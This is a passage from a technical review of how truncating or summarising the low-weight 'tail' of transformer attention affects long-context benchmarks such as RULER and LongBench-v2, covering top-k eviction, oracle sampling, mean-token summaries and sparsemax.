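Their success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because half the tokens in a long text can hold nearly all the attention weight. In the retrieval heads described earlier, 16,384 of 35,483 tokens held 93.8% of the weight, so keeping the best half would leave a tail mass of at most 0.062. SnapKV can also predict more easily which tokens will matter when the question is at the end of the prompt, inside the window it uses for ranking. A follow-up question about something else would be a harder test.

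Keeping half the cache is also not enough for every model. At 16,000 tokens, Mistral-7B's score fell from 87.0 to 77.4 with Ada-KV, 71.9 with SnapKV and 70.4 with PyramidKV. Qwen3-8B averaged 73.6 with Ada-KV and 73.7 with the full cache, but it lost 5 points with SnapKV at 128,000 tokens. Yang and Li tested only 3 to 10% of the examples at each length, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

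### When the full cache scores near chance

Each LongBench-v2 question has four options, so guessing would get about 126 of the 503 questions right, or 25%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 135 correctly with its full cache and 136 with StreamingLLM. The 95% interval for the full-cache score runs from about 23% to 31%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing.

A model this close to chance has almost nothing to lose. Suppose it knows the answers to a share a of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

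a + (1 − a)/4.

For a score of 26.8%, a is about 0.025, or 12 questions. If eviction destroyed all of that knowledge, the score would fall by 1.8 points, less than half the margin of error. Cutting the documents to 32,000 tokens probably helps explain the low starting score, since it can remove the answer before any eviction.

The calculation is rough, because real models don't guess evenly. On questions about structured data, the full-cache model got 2 of 33 right, while random guessing would give about 8. PyramidKV's total of 91 correct answers is also too low for random guessing. PyramidKV may have made the model repeat one letter or give no valid option. A benchmark with scores near chance can therefore reveal a broken output format but barely detect lost information.

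The heads' outputs changed a great deal even where the score did not. Yang and Li measured this for their own method, CertKV, which also stores one summary of the evicted tokens for each head. On government reports of 8,192 tokens, with a quarter or a tenth of the cache, the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's heads differed from the originals by about 40% on average. CertKV's LongBench-v2 scores at those two cache sizes were 26.0 and 24.1, neither clearly different from 26.8. Some of the change in the outputs may be harmless, but these scores are not enough to establish that.

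Qwen3-8B scores 33.2 with its full cache, 8.2 points above guessing, which makes a loss a little easier to detect. StreamingLLM with half the cache scores 29.6, a loss of 44% of that margin, or about a tenth of the full-cache score. SnapKV scores 32.4, a loss of about 10% of the margin. Each score has an uncertainty of about 4 points, so neither loss is firmly established.

Losses in such results are therefore best expressed as a share of the gap between the full-cache score and the floor. The floor can be well above chance, as with the OPT questions that needed no worked examples. Running the benchmark with the document removed gives a better estimate of the floor than chance accuracy does, because it also counts the questions a model can answer from memory.

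## Choosing tasks: finding one fact versus combining many

Many long-context tasks require only one fact from the text, so a benchmark can fail to measure the tail's contribution even when the full model does well on it. A test of the tail also needs tasks that require combining information from many tokens.

### One planted sentence or a long list of words

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has tasks of both types. In one, the prompt is a long run of essays with a hidden sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", followed by a question asking for the number. In the common-word task, the prompt is a list of words, and the answer is the most common ones. For the list "aaa bbb ccc aaa ddd eee ccc fff ggg hhh iii iii", the answer is aaa, ccc and iii. In the tested version, ten words appear 30 times each and all the others 3 times each. Longer prompts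 add rare words but keep the same ten common ones.

A head can find the number by giving nearly all its weight to one sentence. But no single position in the list shows which words are common, because one occurrence of "aaa" looks the same whether the word appears 3 times or 30. The most direct solution is a diffuse head that averages over the whole list. In a list of 30,000 words, each common word would make up 0.1% of that average and each rare word 0.01%, so the average would show which words are common even though no single token had much weight.

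A model could also solve the task with narrower attention. Each occurrence of a word could attend to the earlier occurrences of the same word, at most 29 of them, and store a count in its own vector. The final query would then only have to find the highest counts. So if truncation breaks word extraction, that is evidence about how that model does the task, but it doesn't prove that every transformer needs a long tail for it.

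RULER's frequent-word task has a smaller gap between right and wrong answers. The kth most frequent word's share of the text is proportional to 1/k². The top word is filler, and the model must name the next three, which make up 15.2%, 6.8% and 3.8% of the text. The closest wrong answer makes up 2.4%. A random sample of 500 words would put the 3.8% word ahead of the 2.4% word nearly nine times in ten, so the task requires many tokens but not all of them.

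### Counting with equal weights

Uniform attention gives every visible token the same weight. A head produces it whenever all its scores are equal, for example because its query is zero. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, prove that softmax transformers can use it to count in texts of any length. Suppose a token's value is 1 if it has some property and 0 otherwise. If C of the first i tokens have the property, the head outputs

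C / (i + 1)

The extra 1 is for the start-of-text marker, which has a value of 0. The output is an average rather than a count, but two averages at the same position have the same denominator. A feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token's vector separately, can therefore compare them to find which property is more common.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that averaging can lose token counts. If a model has no information about position and every token can attend to every other, it can't distinguish "10" from "1100", because half the digits are ones in both. This loss does no harm in word extraction, where the model has to find the most frequent words but not how often they occur. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between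 token counts, and notes that models with only uniform layers are a subclass of softmax transformers.

Take the ten tokens B A B A A B A A B A, and leave out the start marker. There are six As and four Bs. Each A has the value (1, 0) and each B has (0, 1), so uniform attention outputs (0.6, 0.4), and A wins. Top-k truncation with k = 3 has to choose among ten equal weights, so the outcome depends on how the code breaks ties:

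| Tokens kept | Output after deletion | Output after renormalisation | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | A |
| First three: B A B | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.33, 0.67) | B |
| Last three: A B A | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.67, 0.33) | A |

Of the 120 ways to choose three tokens, 40 contain more Bs than As, so a random choice gives the wrong answer a third of the time. With 510 As and 490 Bs, it would be wrong almost half the time. Renormalisation can't help, because it multiplies both entries by the same number. A later layer can't recover the majority from this output alone either, because if the first three tokens are kept, the other seven could all be As or all be Bs without changing the output.

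A model with many heads and layers can pass on the missing information in other ways. Even so, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, reports that transformer encoders cannot solve majority if every head attends only to the leftmost of its top-scoring tokens, which is top-k truncation with k = 1 and renormalisation. With ordinary softmax attention, they can count. The limit applies to a fixed model on texts of unlimited length, so a truncated model may still succeed at any given length, especially with a larger k.

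These proofs establish what transformers can compute with a tail of low-weight attention, but not how trained models use it. The diffuse heads that Gibson found in GPT-2 small do at least compute something close to such an average.

### Exact top-k attention on word extraction

Chen and colleagues tested exact top-k attention on RULER tasks of both types, renormalising the kept weights. Accuracy held up on the planted-sentence tasks but fell sharply on common-word and frequent-word extraction. Because the selector always found the true top tokens, the loss can't come from missing a token with a large weight. Their work concerns the generation phase, so the model had presumably processed the list with full attention. If so, it still needed the low-weight tokens while answering, because processing the whole list had not gathered the answer into a few cached tokens.

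An attention sink can make this worse. In the invented head described earlier, the sink has a weight of 0.90. Keeping only the sink and ten other tokens, then renormalising, raises the sink's weight to 0.978 and lowers the weight on the rest of the text from 0.10 to 0.022. Chen and colleagues cite this extra weight on the sink as one reason top-k attention loses information from the text. Sampling tokens instead of always taking the top ones improved scores by up to 3 points on common words and 8 on frequent words.

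Exact top-k attention also failed on multi-step arithmetic. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on problems set in texts of about 4,000 tokens:

| Tokens kept | 2 operations | 4 operations | 5 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.4 | 71.4 | 26.8 |
| 6% | 78.6 | 62.9 | 20.8 |
| 4% | 76.2 | 59.0 | 19.2 |
| 2% | 71.5 | 44.0 | 11.3 |

With 2% of the tokens, the model retained 82% of its full score on problems with two operations, 62% with four and 42% with five. The score fell faster than it would if each operation were equally likely to survive truncation, in which case 82% after two operations would imply 67% after four and 61% after five. Truncation lowered the score even on two-operation problems, which depend on only a few numbers, so it can do harm even when the answer is not an average over the text. This may be because the model relies on the tail to find and combine those numbers.

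A RULER average can hide a failure on word extraction. Eight of its 13 standard tasks are versions of the planted-sentence task, and only two are word extraction. Losing 30 points on each of those two would lower the average by 4.6 points. The earlier result in which eight tokens per query matched full attention was a RULER average, so it does not rule out such a loss.

Yang and Li later found no statistically significant difference between exact and top-k attention on retrieval and aggregation tasks, using a model trained with ordinary attention. So the failure on word extraction may not extend to every aggregation task or every budget.

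### Nine tasks in *The Sparse Frontier*

Nawrot and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, but with fast approximate selectors instead of exact top-k. Three of their six methods skip query-key pairs while the model reads the prompt:

- Vertical-Slash keeps some tokens for all queries, plus tokens at certain fixed distances behind each query.
- FlexPrefill uses the same patterns but varies the number of tokens to reach a coverage target.
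- Block-Sparse divides the text into blocks of 16 tokens and chooses which earlier blocks each block of queries can read.

The other three act while the model generates its answer. SnapKV and Ada-SnapKV (the Ada-KV method described earlier) evict tokens, while Quest keeps the full cache and reads selected pages of 16 tokens for each query.

The researchers ran these methods on four Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion, and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The texts had 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. They also tested texts of 128,000 tokens, but only with Vertical-Slash and Quest, and only on Qwen and Llama. Sparsity, the share of query-key pairs skipped, ranged from 0 to 0.95. They tested 7,065 configurations in total, with 50 or 100 examples each.

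They classified the tasks by scope (how much of the text the answer requires) and dispersion (how hard the relevant parts are to find). Three tasks use generated stories. In each chapter, a traveller visits a city, talks to someone and acquires an item.

| Tasks | What the model must do | When accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, QuALITY, TOEFL | Answer a question about one numbered document among many | Little loss even at 0.95 sparsity |
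| RULER needles, Story Retrieval | Find 4 planted values, or answer 16 questions about named chapters | Substantial loss at 0.8 to 0.9 |
| RULER common words, Story Filtering | Find the 10 most common words, or the 3 chapters without a purchase | From 0.5 to 0.67 with some methods |
| RULER variable tracking, Story Multi-hop | Follow a chain of assignments, or name the item acquired just before another | From 0.5 to 0.67 with some methods |

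Common words and Story Filtering have high scope, because the model must check the whole text. Variable tracking and Story Multi-hop have high dispersion but need only a few facts. Since a model can fail any of the four at modest sparsity, failure alone does not show that it was averaging over many tokens.

The selectors probably cause much of this early damage. At a sparsity of 0.5, a cache of 64,000 tokens still holds 32,000, and the half with the highest weights usually accounts for most of the attention. Results also differ between methods at the same sparsity. Vertical-Slash did well on retrieval, while Block-Sparse did better on tasks such as variable tracking and Story Filtering, probably because it can choose different tokens for different parts of the text.

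Losses on tasks with several questions may have a similar cause. SnapKV ranks tokens using only the last 256 tokens of the prompt, but the questions and instructions in Story Retrieval average 458 tokens, so some questions may not affect which tokens it keeps. Quest selects tokens again for every query, and it generalised better across tasks. It did worse than Ada-SnapKV on RULER's needles, which are random strings, because its pages are too coarse to separate tokens with similar keys.

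FlexPrefill's result is more relevant to the tail. Despite its flexible budget, FlexPrefill only matched or underperformed Vertical-Slash. Nawrot and colleagues think sinks are the likely reason, since a method can reach its coverage target with a few very high-weight tokens and miss information in the long tail. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the earlier warning about coverage figures that include the sink.

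The prompts called for a short explanation before the answer, which gave the generation methods more text to affect. In those tests, the model still processed the prompt with full attention.

At the same sparsity, models lost less on longer texts. When they kept a twentieth of the pairs, they lost on average 33% of their full score at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To hold the loss near 20%, they had to keep about a tenth of the text at 16,000 tokens (roughly 1,600 tokens), a fifteenth at 32,000 (2,200) and a twentieth at 64,000 (3,300). The number of tokens kept doubled while the text became four times as long. These figures average over all tasks and methods, so they do not show that the number needed for counting words grows this slowly.

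Averaging also hid the effect of model size. Across all tasks, larger models were neither clearly more nor clearly less tolerant of sparsity. But on Story Retrieval and RULER's needle tasks, which every Qwen model did almost perfectly with full attention, a sparsity of 0.95 lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 0.20 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the 7-billion model's by 0.50. On variable tracking and Story Filtering, the larger model lost more, 0.21 compared with 0.03. The smaller model's score with full attention was much lower on these harder tasks, so it had less room to fall. But the larger model also lost a bigger share of its score, and Nawrot and colleagues attribute this to its working closer to the limit of its ability. Floor effects may contribute, because a wrong list of chapters or variables can still earn partial credit.

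The favourable headline result, that large models with sparse attention beat smaller models with full attention given the same compute, uses the average over all nine tasks. If full attention scored 0.80 on every task, and a sparse method matched it on seven but scored half as much on the other two, the average would fall only to 0.71.

### When dropping the tail helps

If a head only has to retrieve one token's value, the other tokens' values add noise to its output. The useful token may rank first and still have little weight, because thousands of others share the rest. Top-k truncation with renormalisation then increases the useful token's weight.

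Yang and Li analyse this in a planted-token model. One token has a high score and a special value vector. The others have random scores from a normal distribution, and random values that do not depend on the scores. The ideal output is a mixture,

α × planted value + (1 − α) × average of the other values.

With α = 1 the target is the planted token's value, and with α = 0 it is an average of the other tokens' values. If a method gives the planted token a weight w, its error is about |α − w| times the distance between the planted value and the average of the others, plus some random error. Full attention gives the planted token a smaller weight than truncated attention does, so full attention is better when α is below the midpoint of the two weights, and truncated attention is better when α is above it.

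For example, suppose 100,000 other tokens have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the planted token scores 8. Full attention gives the planted token a weight of only about 0.018. Keeping the top 16 tokens and renormalising raises it to about 0.80. With the distance set to 1 and the random error left out, the errors are:

| Target | Full attention | Top 16, renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Planted value (α = 1) | 0.98 | 0.20 |
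| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Average of the others (α = 0) | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The two methods are equally good at α = 0.41. With a million other tokens, the planted token's weight would fall tenfold to about 0.002 under full attention, but only to about 0.7 under truncation. In this model, truncation becomes more useful for finding one fact as texts get longer.

The theorem requires the planted token's attention score to be high enough to survive truncation but too low to dominate full attention. The other kept tokens must also share their weight fairly evenly. Real distractors can break these conditions. Hsieh and colleagues filled the text with needles similar to the right one, and Yi-34B's test score fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. Such distractors probably have attention scores almost as high as the target's, so top-k truncation would keep many of them.

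In a controlled simulation, Yang and Li found the predicted switch at α = 0.50. They then estimated α for real retrieval and aggregation tasks to predict whether full or top-k attention would be more accurate. The estimates varied between tasks, but the sign of the accuracy difference did not follow the model's predictions.

One possible reason is that a trained network's later layers have adapted to the output of full attention. If a head normally passes on 0.018 of the planted value, later layers may have learned to detect that weak signal, and a much stronger one may not help them. The simulation also has one head and one target, whereas a real answer depends on many heads that may each need a different mixture. The planted-token model explains how dropping the tail can help, but knowing whether a task is retrieval or aggregation is not enough to predict whether it will.

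### A minimum set of tasks

A test of the tail should include at least these six tasks:

- one planted fact, as a baseline on which truncation should do little harm;
- several planted facts in one prompt, with similar distractors;
- a chain of facts, such as variable tracking;
- common-word or frequent-word extraction, to test counting;
- a task in ordinary prose that covers the whole text, such as Story Filtering;
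- multi-step arithmetic with a short prompt and a long answer, so that truncation affects most of the text.

The prose task is there because Hsieh and colleagues could not verify that their word lists predict performance on realistic long-context tasks.

RULER's planted-sentence and word-list tasks also use different text, so a difference in accuracy between them may not come from the type of question. A better comparison would use the same numbered word list for both tasks and ask either for word number 517 or for the ten most common words. If the question comes after the list and the model reads the list with full attention, the list's cached keys and values are identical in both cases. Any difference in the effect of truncation must then come from the question and the answer.

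For each task and text length, the results should give the full model's score, the floor, the truncated model's score and the share of the gap that truncation removed. The summary should report the worst task as well as the mean. The full model's score matters because models often fail at counting even with full attention, and truncating a model that isn't counting can't test whether counting needs the tail. On the common-words task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output was text copied from the worked example in the prompt. Mistral-7B sometimes answered with words such as "the" and "a" instead of counting the list.

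The worst task also needs enough examples, because picking the lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates the damage. With 50 examples, a score between 0 and 1 can have a standard error of up to 0.07. With an error that large, the lowest score among nine unaffected tasks would fall about 0.10 below its true value on average. With the 500 examples per task that Hsieh and colleagues used, the shortfall would be about 0.03. Running the worst task again on new examples would remove this bias.

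## Replacing the tail with a summary

When removing the tail harms a model, its predictions may depend on individual low-weight tokens or only on their average. The harm may also come from the extra weight that renormalisation puts on the kept tokens. Replacing the tail with a summary helps to separate these causes. If one averaged vector restores the predictions, they depended on the combined values of the tail tokens but not on how the head ranked those tokens.

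### Five outputs for one head

Take the four-token example again, in the version where "home" has the value (0, 4), and keep only "Mary". Full attention outputs (3.03, 0.82).

| What stands in for the tail | Output | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with renormalisation | (4, 0) | 1.27 |
| Nothing, with deletion | (3.03, 0) | 0.82 |
| One mean token that counts as three | (3.10, 0.60) | 0.23 |
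| Plain average of the tail's values, with the true tail mass | (3.03, 0.65) | 0.17 |
| The tail's weighted sum | (3.03, 0.82) | 0 |

The mean token has the average key and the average value of the three tail tokens. Its score is the average of their scores, (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, because a dot product with an average key is the average of the dot products. Adding log 3 to the score makes the token count three times, since exp(0.67 + log 3) = 3 × exp(0.67) = 5.84. Its weight is then 5.84/(20.09 + 5.84) = 0.225, and its value is (0, 2.67).

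A model can store the average key, the average value and the count, then use them for any later query without reading the tail again. But this mean token usually gets too little weight. The true exponentials add up to 6.44, not 5.84, because the average of the scores' exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average score. *ClusterAttention* (2026) identifies the same shortfall in its error analysis. If a large tail's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean token has exp(−σ²/2) of the correct exponential, which is 88% for σ = 0.5 and 14% for σ = 2.

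Using the true tail mass avoids the shortfall but requires computing every score. The remaining error arises because the plain average weights the three tail tokens equally, while the head gives "went" and "home" more weight than "and".

### Sampling tokens in proportion to their weight

Chen and colleagues instead use a method they call oracle sampling. It draws tokens at random with replacement, each with probability equal to its attention weight, and outputs the unweighted average of their values. In the example, four draws might give "Mary" three times and "went" once, for an output of (3, 1).

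The average over many such samples is exactly the full output, so the method has no bias towards large weights. But a single sample is noisy. For B draws, the expected squared error is

(α₁|v₁|² + … + αₙ|vₙ|² − |z|²) / B

In the example, this makes the typical error 1.18 with four draws and 0.24 with a hundred, about the same as with the mean token.

A large sample can require reading only a few tokens, because heavy tokens are drawn repeatedly and the model needs to read each only once. In B draws, the expected number of different tokens is at most 1 + B(1 − w), where w is the largest weight. With a sink of weight 0.90, 1,000 draws include at most 101 different tokens on average. In a text of 16,000 tokens, oracle sampling reduced the output error by up to a factor of four compared with top-k attention. Top-k was better only with budgets of about 12,000 tokens or more.

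The method also changes the interpretation of the arithmetic problems in the previous section, where top-k attention lost many points. These are scores for Llama-3.1-8B with about 4,000 tokens of text:

| Method | Share of tokens read | 2 operations | 4 operations | 5 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 87.4 | 71.4 | 26.8 |
| Top-k | 2% | 71.5 | 44.0 | 11.3 |
| Oracle sampling | 2% | 88.1 | 72.4 | 27.6 |
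| Oracle sampling | 1% | 88.5 | 69.2 | 26.2 |
| Sampling by hashing | 2% | 68.3 | 43.5 | 11.7 |

In the second and third rows, top-k attention and oracle sampling read the same number of tokens, but only top-k hurt performance. Reading 2% of the tokens at each step is therefore enough if they represent the whole distribution. Oracle sampling picks the low-weight tokens at random, so no particular ones can be essential. Part of the gain may simply come from the sink's weight, which renormalised top-k attention inflates and oracle sampling leaves correct on average.

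The last row is MagicPIG, the practical version. It uses hash tables to avoid computing all the weights. The tables tend to return keys that point in a similar direction to the query, and MagicPIG corrects for each key's chance of being found. At 2% it did no better than top-k on these problems. So the good results depend on knowing the true weights, which makes the method better suited to an experiment than to a fast system.

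Chen and colleagues also considered drawing tokens in proportion to attention weight times the length of the value vector, which gives the lowest variance of any unbiased scheme, but accuracy was worse. They suspect that this rule draws the attention sink too rarely, because the sink's value vector is short.

### Smaller output errors with nearly the same weight errors

*OpenAttention* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares dropping the tail, sampling it and replacing it with a mean token. Its sampling baseline draws tail tokens uniformly, unlike oracle sampling, and scales them up to stand for the rest. With 150 draws from 30,000 tokens, it counts each drawn token 200 times and ignores the others. The sample will probably miss the few tail tokens that matter most.

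They measured the error in the weights as the sum of the absolute errors in the tokens' exponentials, divided by the sum of the true exponentials. By this measure, dropping the tail gives an error equal to the tail mass, and a small uniform sample gives an expected error of almost twice that. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B when it reads 1% of a cache of about 32,000 tokens. HashAttention is a fast selector that finds likely top tokens from compressed codes.

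| Selector | Tail dropped | Uniform sample | One mean token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashAttention | 0.286 | 0.623 | 0.280 |
| Exact top-k | 0.091 | 0.218 | 0.085 |

Replacing the tail with a mean token is barely better than dropping it. But on the two heads whose outputs Yu and colleagues examined, the mean token gave the lowest output error at every budget with HashAttention and at small budgets with exact top-k.

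The two measures can disagree because errors in the weights of individual tokens matter less if those tokens have similar values. Suppose the kept tokens have exponentiated scores that sum to 10 and an average value of 0. The tail has two tokens with exponentials 8 and 1/8, both with the value 1. Their average score is 0, so replacing them with the mean token gives each an exponential of 1.

| | Tail dropped | Mean token |
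|---|---|---|
| Sum of errors in the exponentials | 8 + 0.125 = 8.125 | 7 + 0.875 = 7.875 |
| Output (full attention gives 0.448) | 0 | 0.167 |
| Output error | 0.448 | 0.282 |

The error in the weights falls by 3% and the error in the output by 37%. The mean token assigns weight to the wrong tail token, but that weight still moves the output in the right direction. If the light token had the value −1 instead, the average value would be 0 and the mean token would not help. A large improvement in the output therefore suggests that the tail's value vectors have a common direction.

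The weight error remains high because the scores in these tails are widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the scores were normally distributed, the exponential of one mean token's score would be only about 5% of the correct value, too small to replace the tail for most queries.

### Several cluster means

A model can reduce the spread by dividing the tail into clusters of tokens with similar scores and giving each cluster its own mean token. OpenAttention does this in four steps:

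1. After the model has read the prompt, the method groups the cached tokens into clusters whose keys tend to get similar scores from typical queries. It stores each cluster's size, mean key and mean value, and the spread of its keys.
2. For each query, it reads the sink, a few recent tokens and a few tokens that a selector ranks highest.
3. It estimates how wrong each cluster's mean token would be. The estimate is high for clusters that combine a lot of weight with widely spread scores, and the method reads more individual tokens from those.
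4. It gives the unread tokens in each cluster one mean token, corrected for their number.

With 64 clusters, the standard deviation of scores within a cluster was 1.05. If we again assume the scores are normally distributed, a mean token's exponential is about 58% of the correct value, instead of 5%.

Yu and colleagues tested this on seven RULER tasks that are hard for sparse attention, using Llama-3.1-8B with 32,000 tokens of context and 200 examples per task. OpenAttention scored 86.3 when reading 1% of the cache, compared with 87.0 for full attention and 48.2 for the best competing method, HashAttention with its tail dropped. When reading 3%, OpenAttention also stayed within a point of full attention on two other models and on texts of up to 96,000 tokens.

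The 1% is about 320 cached vectors per query, including 96 for the cluster statistics. This count excludes the selector's scan of a compressed copy of every key. The model processed the context with full attention and used the sparse method only for the question and the answer, so the tail had already affected the cached keys and values.

MagicPIG scored only 10.5 at this budget, but the test conditions were unfavorable to it. Its released code keeps full attention in two layers, and its developers applied sampling only while the model generated the answer. Yu and colleagues did neither, and they note that MagicPIG is known to do worse under these conditions.

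### Better summary or better selection?

OpenAttention differs from its rivals in both how it selects tokens and how it treats the tail. Scores on individual tasks suggest that selection explains much of the gap. Two tasks that hide a fact among many similar ones account for two thirds of the 38-point lead over HashAttention. On one of them, HashAttention scored 0 and OpenAttention scored 97. Such a task requires reading the few tokens that contain a random identifier, and an average of thousands of other tokens is unlikely to supply it.

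An ablation at a 5% budget separates the two contributions more directly. The first column of scores is the average over all seven tasks.

| Selector and treatment of the tail | All tasks | Frequent words | Hardest needle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 87.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| HashAttention, tail dropped | 71.6 | 87.3 | 50.5 |
| HashAttention, uniform sample | 67.4 | 91.7 | 31.5 |
| HashAttention, mean tokens | 77.9 | 92.8 | 63.0 |
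| Better selector, mean tokens | 86.7 | 92.0 | 99.5 |

With the same selector, replacing the tail with mean tokens scored 6.4 points higher than dropping it. Switching to a better selector added another 8.8 points. Using the error estimates to choose extra tokens, instead of the better selector, raised the score from 77.9 to 85.9. Both changes improve what the model reads exactly.

Mean tokens recovered 5.5 of the 6 points lost on frequent words, but only about a quarter of the loss on the needle task. The better selector recovered almost all of the loss on the needle task but gave no further improvement on frequent words. We would expect this if counting words requires only an average of the tail, while finding a fact requires particular tokens. With 200 examples, however, a difference of 5.5 points on one task is only suggestive.

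The experiment lacks a run with the better selector and no mean tokens, so we can't tell how much the summary still contributes once selection is good. It may contribute little on most of these tasks.

The missing run matters because the tail left by a practical selector includes heavy tokens that the selector missed. At a 1% budget, the tokens that HashAttention left out held 0.286 of the weight on average, compared with 0.092 for exact top-k, so more than two thirds of the weight it lost was due to poor selection. When the model read a thirty-second of the cache, HashAttention found 63% of the true top 32 tokens and OpenAttention's selector found 94%. A summary that compensates for missed heavy tokens is useful to an engineer, but testing whether low-weight tokens matter requires an exact selector.

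### The true tail mass with a plain average

Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, used an exact selector. They kept the top k tokens, gave them their original weights, and put the whole tail mass t on the plain average u of the tail's values:

output = (1 − t)m_S + t u

Using the plain average u gives an error of t(u − m_T), compared with t(m_S − m_T) for renormalisation. It therefore reduces the error if u is closer to the tail's weighted average m_T than the kept tokens' average m_S is.

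Salishev and colleagues prove that no estimate based on the kept tokens, their scores, the tail mass and all the values has a lower expected squared error than this one, if every ordering of the tail's scores is equally likely given that information. Real tails probably break this condition, for example if recent tokens tend to score higher than distant ones.

They tested the substitution on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with texts of 128 tokens and no retraining. The original loss was 4.55.

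| Tokens kept | Mean tail mass | Rise in loss, tail dropped | Rise in loss, plain average | Share of the damage repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.023 | 0.0072 | 0.0017 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.062 | 0.0390 | 0.0088 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.123 | 0.1316 | 0.0326 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.3737 | 0.1038 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.440 | 2.0885 | 0.6308 | 70% |

The substitute repairs about three quarters of the damage at every k, even when the tail holds 44% of the weight. This is the clearest evidence in this section that a language model can use much of its tail as a single average. The remaining quarter depends on how the head distributes weight within the tail.

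The table also lacks a comparison with deletion. "Tail dropped" there means renormalisation, so the substitute both restores the kept tokens to their original weights and adds an average value. Deletion would only restore the weights. In the earlier tests on larger models, renormalisation usually needed fewer tokens than deletion, which suggests that the average value is what helps, but those tests didn't include Pythia-70M. Pythia-70M is also tiny, and 128 tokens is a very short text.

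Results on image models show that an error in the tail mass can spoil a good summary. Salishev and colleagues replaced the true mass with a constant for each block of layers. In an image classifier that kept 8 of 197 tokens, the constant scored 73.8 percentage points higher than dropping the tail. But in a model that sharpens images, with 16 of 256 tokens kept, the constant did worse than dropping the tail, while the true mass did better. The tail mass in that model averaged 0.57 and varied by about 0.2 from query to query, so one constant was often far off. If a summary fails, the experimenter should check its weight before concluding that the model needs individual tokens.

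### A tail from another document

Yang and Li's control, described earlier, is evidence against the idea that an average works because the tail is much the same in every text, which would let an explanation treat it as a fixed offset. Adding another document's tail sum gave an error of 1.44, compared with 1.0 for adding nothing and 1.41 for adding a random vector of the right length. Across the five models, the error from another document's tail ranged from 1.39 in Qwen3-8B to 1.47 in Mistral-7B. Random vectors with matched covariance gave a larger error of 2.05.

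If the added vector is as long as the true sum and at an angle θ to it, the error is √(2 − 2 cos θ). For an error of 1.44, the cosine would be about −0.04, so the other document's tail would be nearly perpendicular to the true sum.

The measured error is so close to 1.41, the value for a cosine of 0, that any common part of the tails must be small, at least on average over heads. An error above 1 would not have been enough to show this. A vector of the right length improves on adding nothing only if the cosine is above 0.5, so tails with a moderate common part, say a cosine of 0.4, would also give an error above 1, in this case 1.10.

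Together with the Pythia-70M result, this suggests that much of a tail's effect depends on the input but not on the exact weights of the tail's tokens. Gibson's diffuse heads in GPT-2 small are a plausible example, since their output resembles a summary of a particular text's vocabulary. The control doesn't show which aspect of the input matters, because changing the document also changes the query. Swapping tail sums between two queries in the same document would separate the effect of the text from that of the query.

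### Where summaries add little

CertKV, Yang and Li's eviction method, summarizes the evicted tokens in a single entry in each head's cache, but the summary brought almost no benefit. The entry's key and value are averages of the evicted tokens' keys and values, with weights estimated from recent queries.

On LongBench-v2, with a tenth of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.7 without the summary, 24.1 with it and 24.5 with a calibrated version. The margin of error was 3.7 points, so no variant was decisively better. The model is close to guessing on this benchmark, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the summary helps.

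The head outputs are more informative. Yang and Li compared the summary with one more real token in its place, on 40 government reports of 8,192 tokens. The average output error was about 0.395 with the real token and 0.00015 higher with the summary. When a tenth of the cache was kept, the summary replaced about 7,400 tokens, so a good summary should have reduced the error far more than one extra token could.

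The summary's design may explain why it failed. Yang and Li's definition does not correct for the number of tokens the summary represents, so 7,400 tokens may get about as much weight as a single token. The averages also reflect past queries, and later queries may weight the evicted tokens differently. CertKV's result is therefore good evidence against this summary but weaker evidence that the tail cannot be summarised.

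Results from video generation are mixed. *Reducing Attention Distribution Error with Unified Tail Aggregation for Sparse Attention* (ICML 2026), by largely the same group as OpenAttention, reports that one aggregated tail score cut the mean squared error by up to 97.4% compared with exact top-k at 50% sparsity. But *ESTRA* (2026) found that, at larger budgets, adding mean tokens can increase the output error when the method selects individual tokens, although it still helps when the method selects whole clusters.

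*TriTile* (2026) compared two low-compute approximations of attention in video models, applying each to one block of tokens at a time. One replaced the block with its mean key and value, and the other kept every token but computed attention with 4-bit numbers. Both errors grew roughly in proportion to the block's attention weight, but the 4-bit error was only a fifth to a quarter as large. In these models, averaging a block evidently discards differences between tokens that even very coarse rounding preserves.

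## Training models that have no tail

All the models tested so far were trained with softmax, so their other parts learned in the presence of a tail of low-weight attention. Another approach is to train or retrain a model so that most tokens get a weight of exactly zero. If this model performs as well as an ordinary one, the task does not require low-weight attention, although the ordinary model may still use it.

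Some of these models replace softmax with a function that can return zeros. Most large ones keep softmax but apply it only to the tokens a selector chooses.

### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo introduced sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). Sparsemax returns the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores in straight-line distance, an operation called projection. With two tokens, the allowed weights form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point on the segment closest to the scores (2, 0) is the end (1, 0), so the second token gets a weight of exactly zero.

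In practice, sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero. For the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
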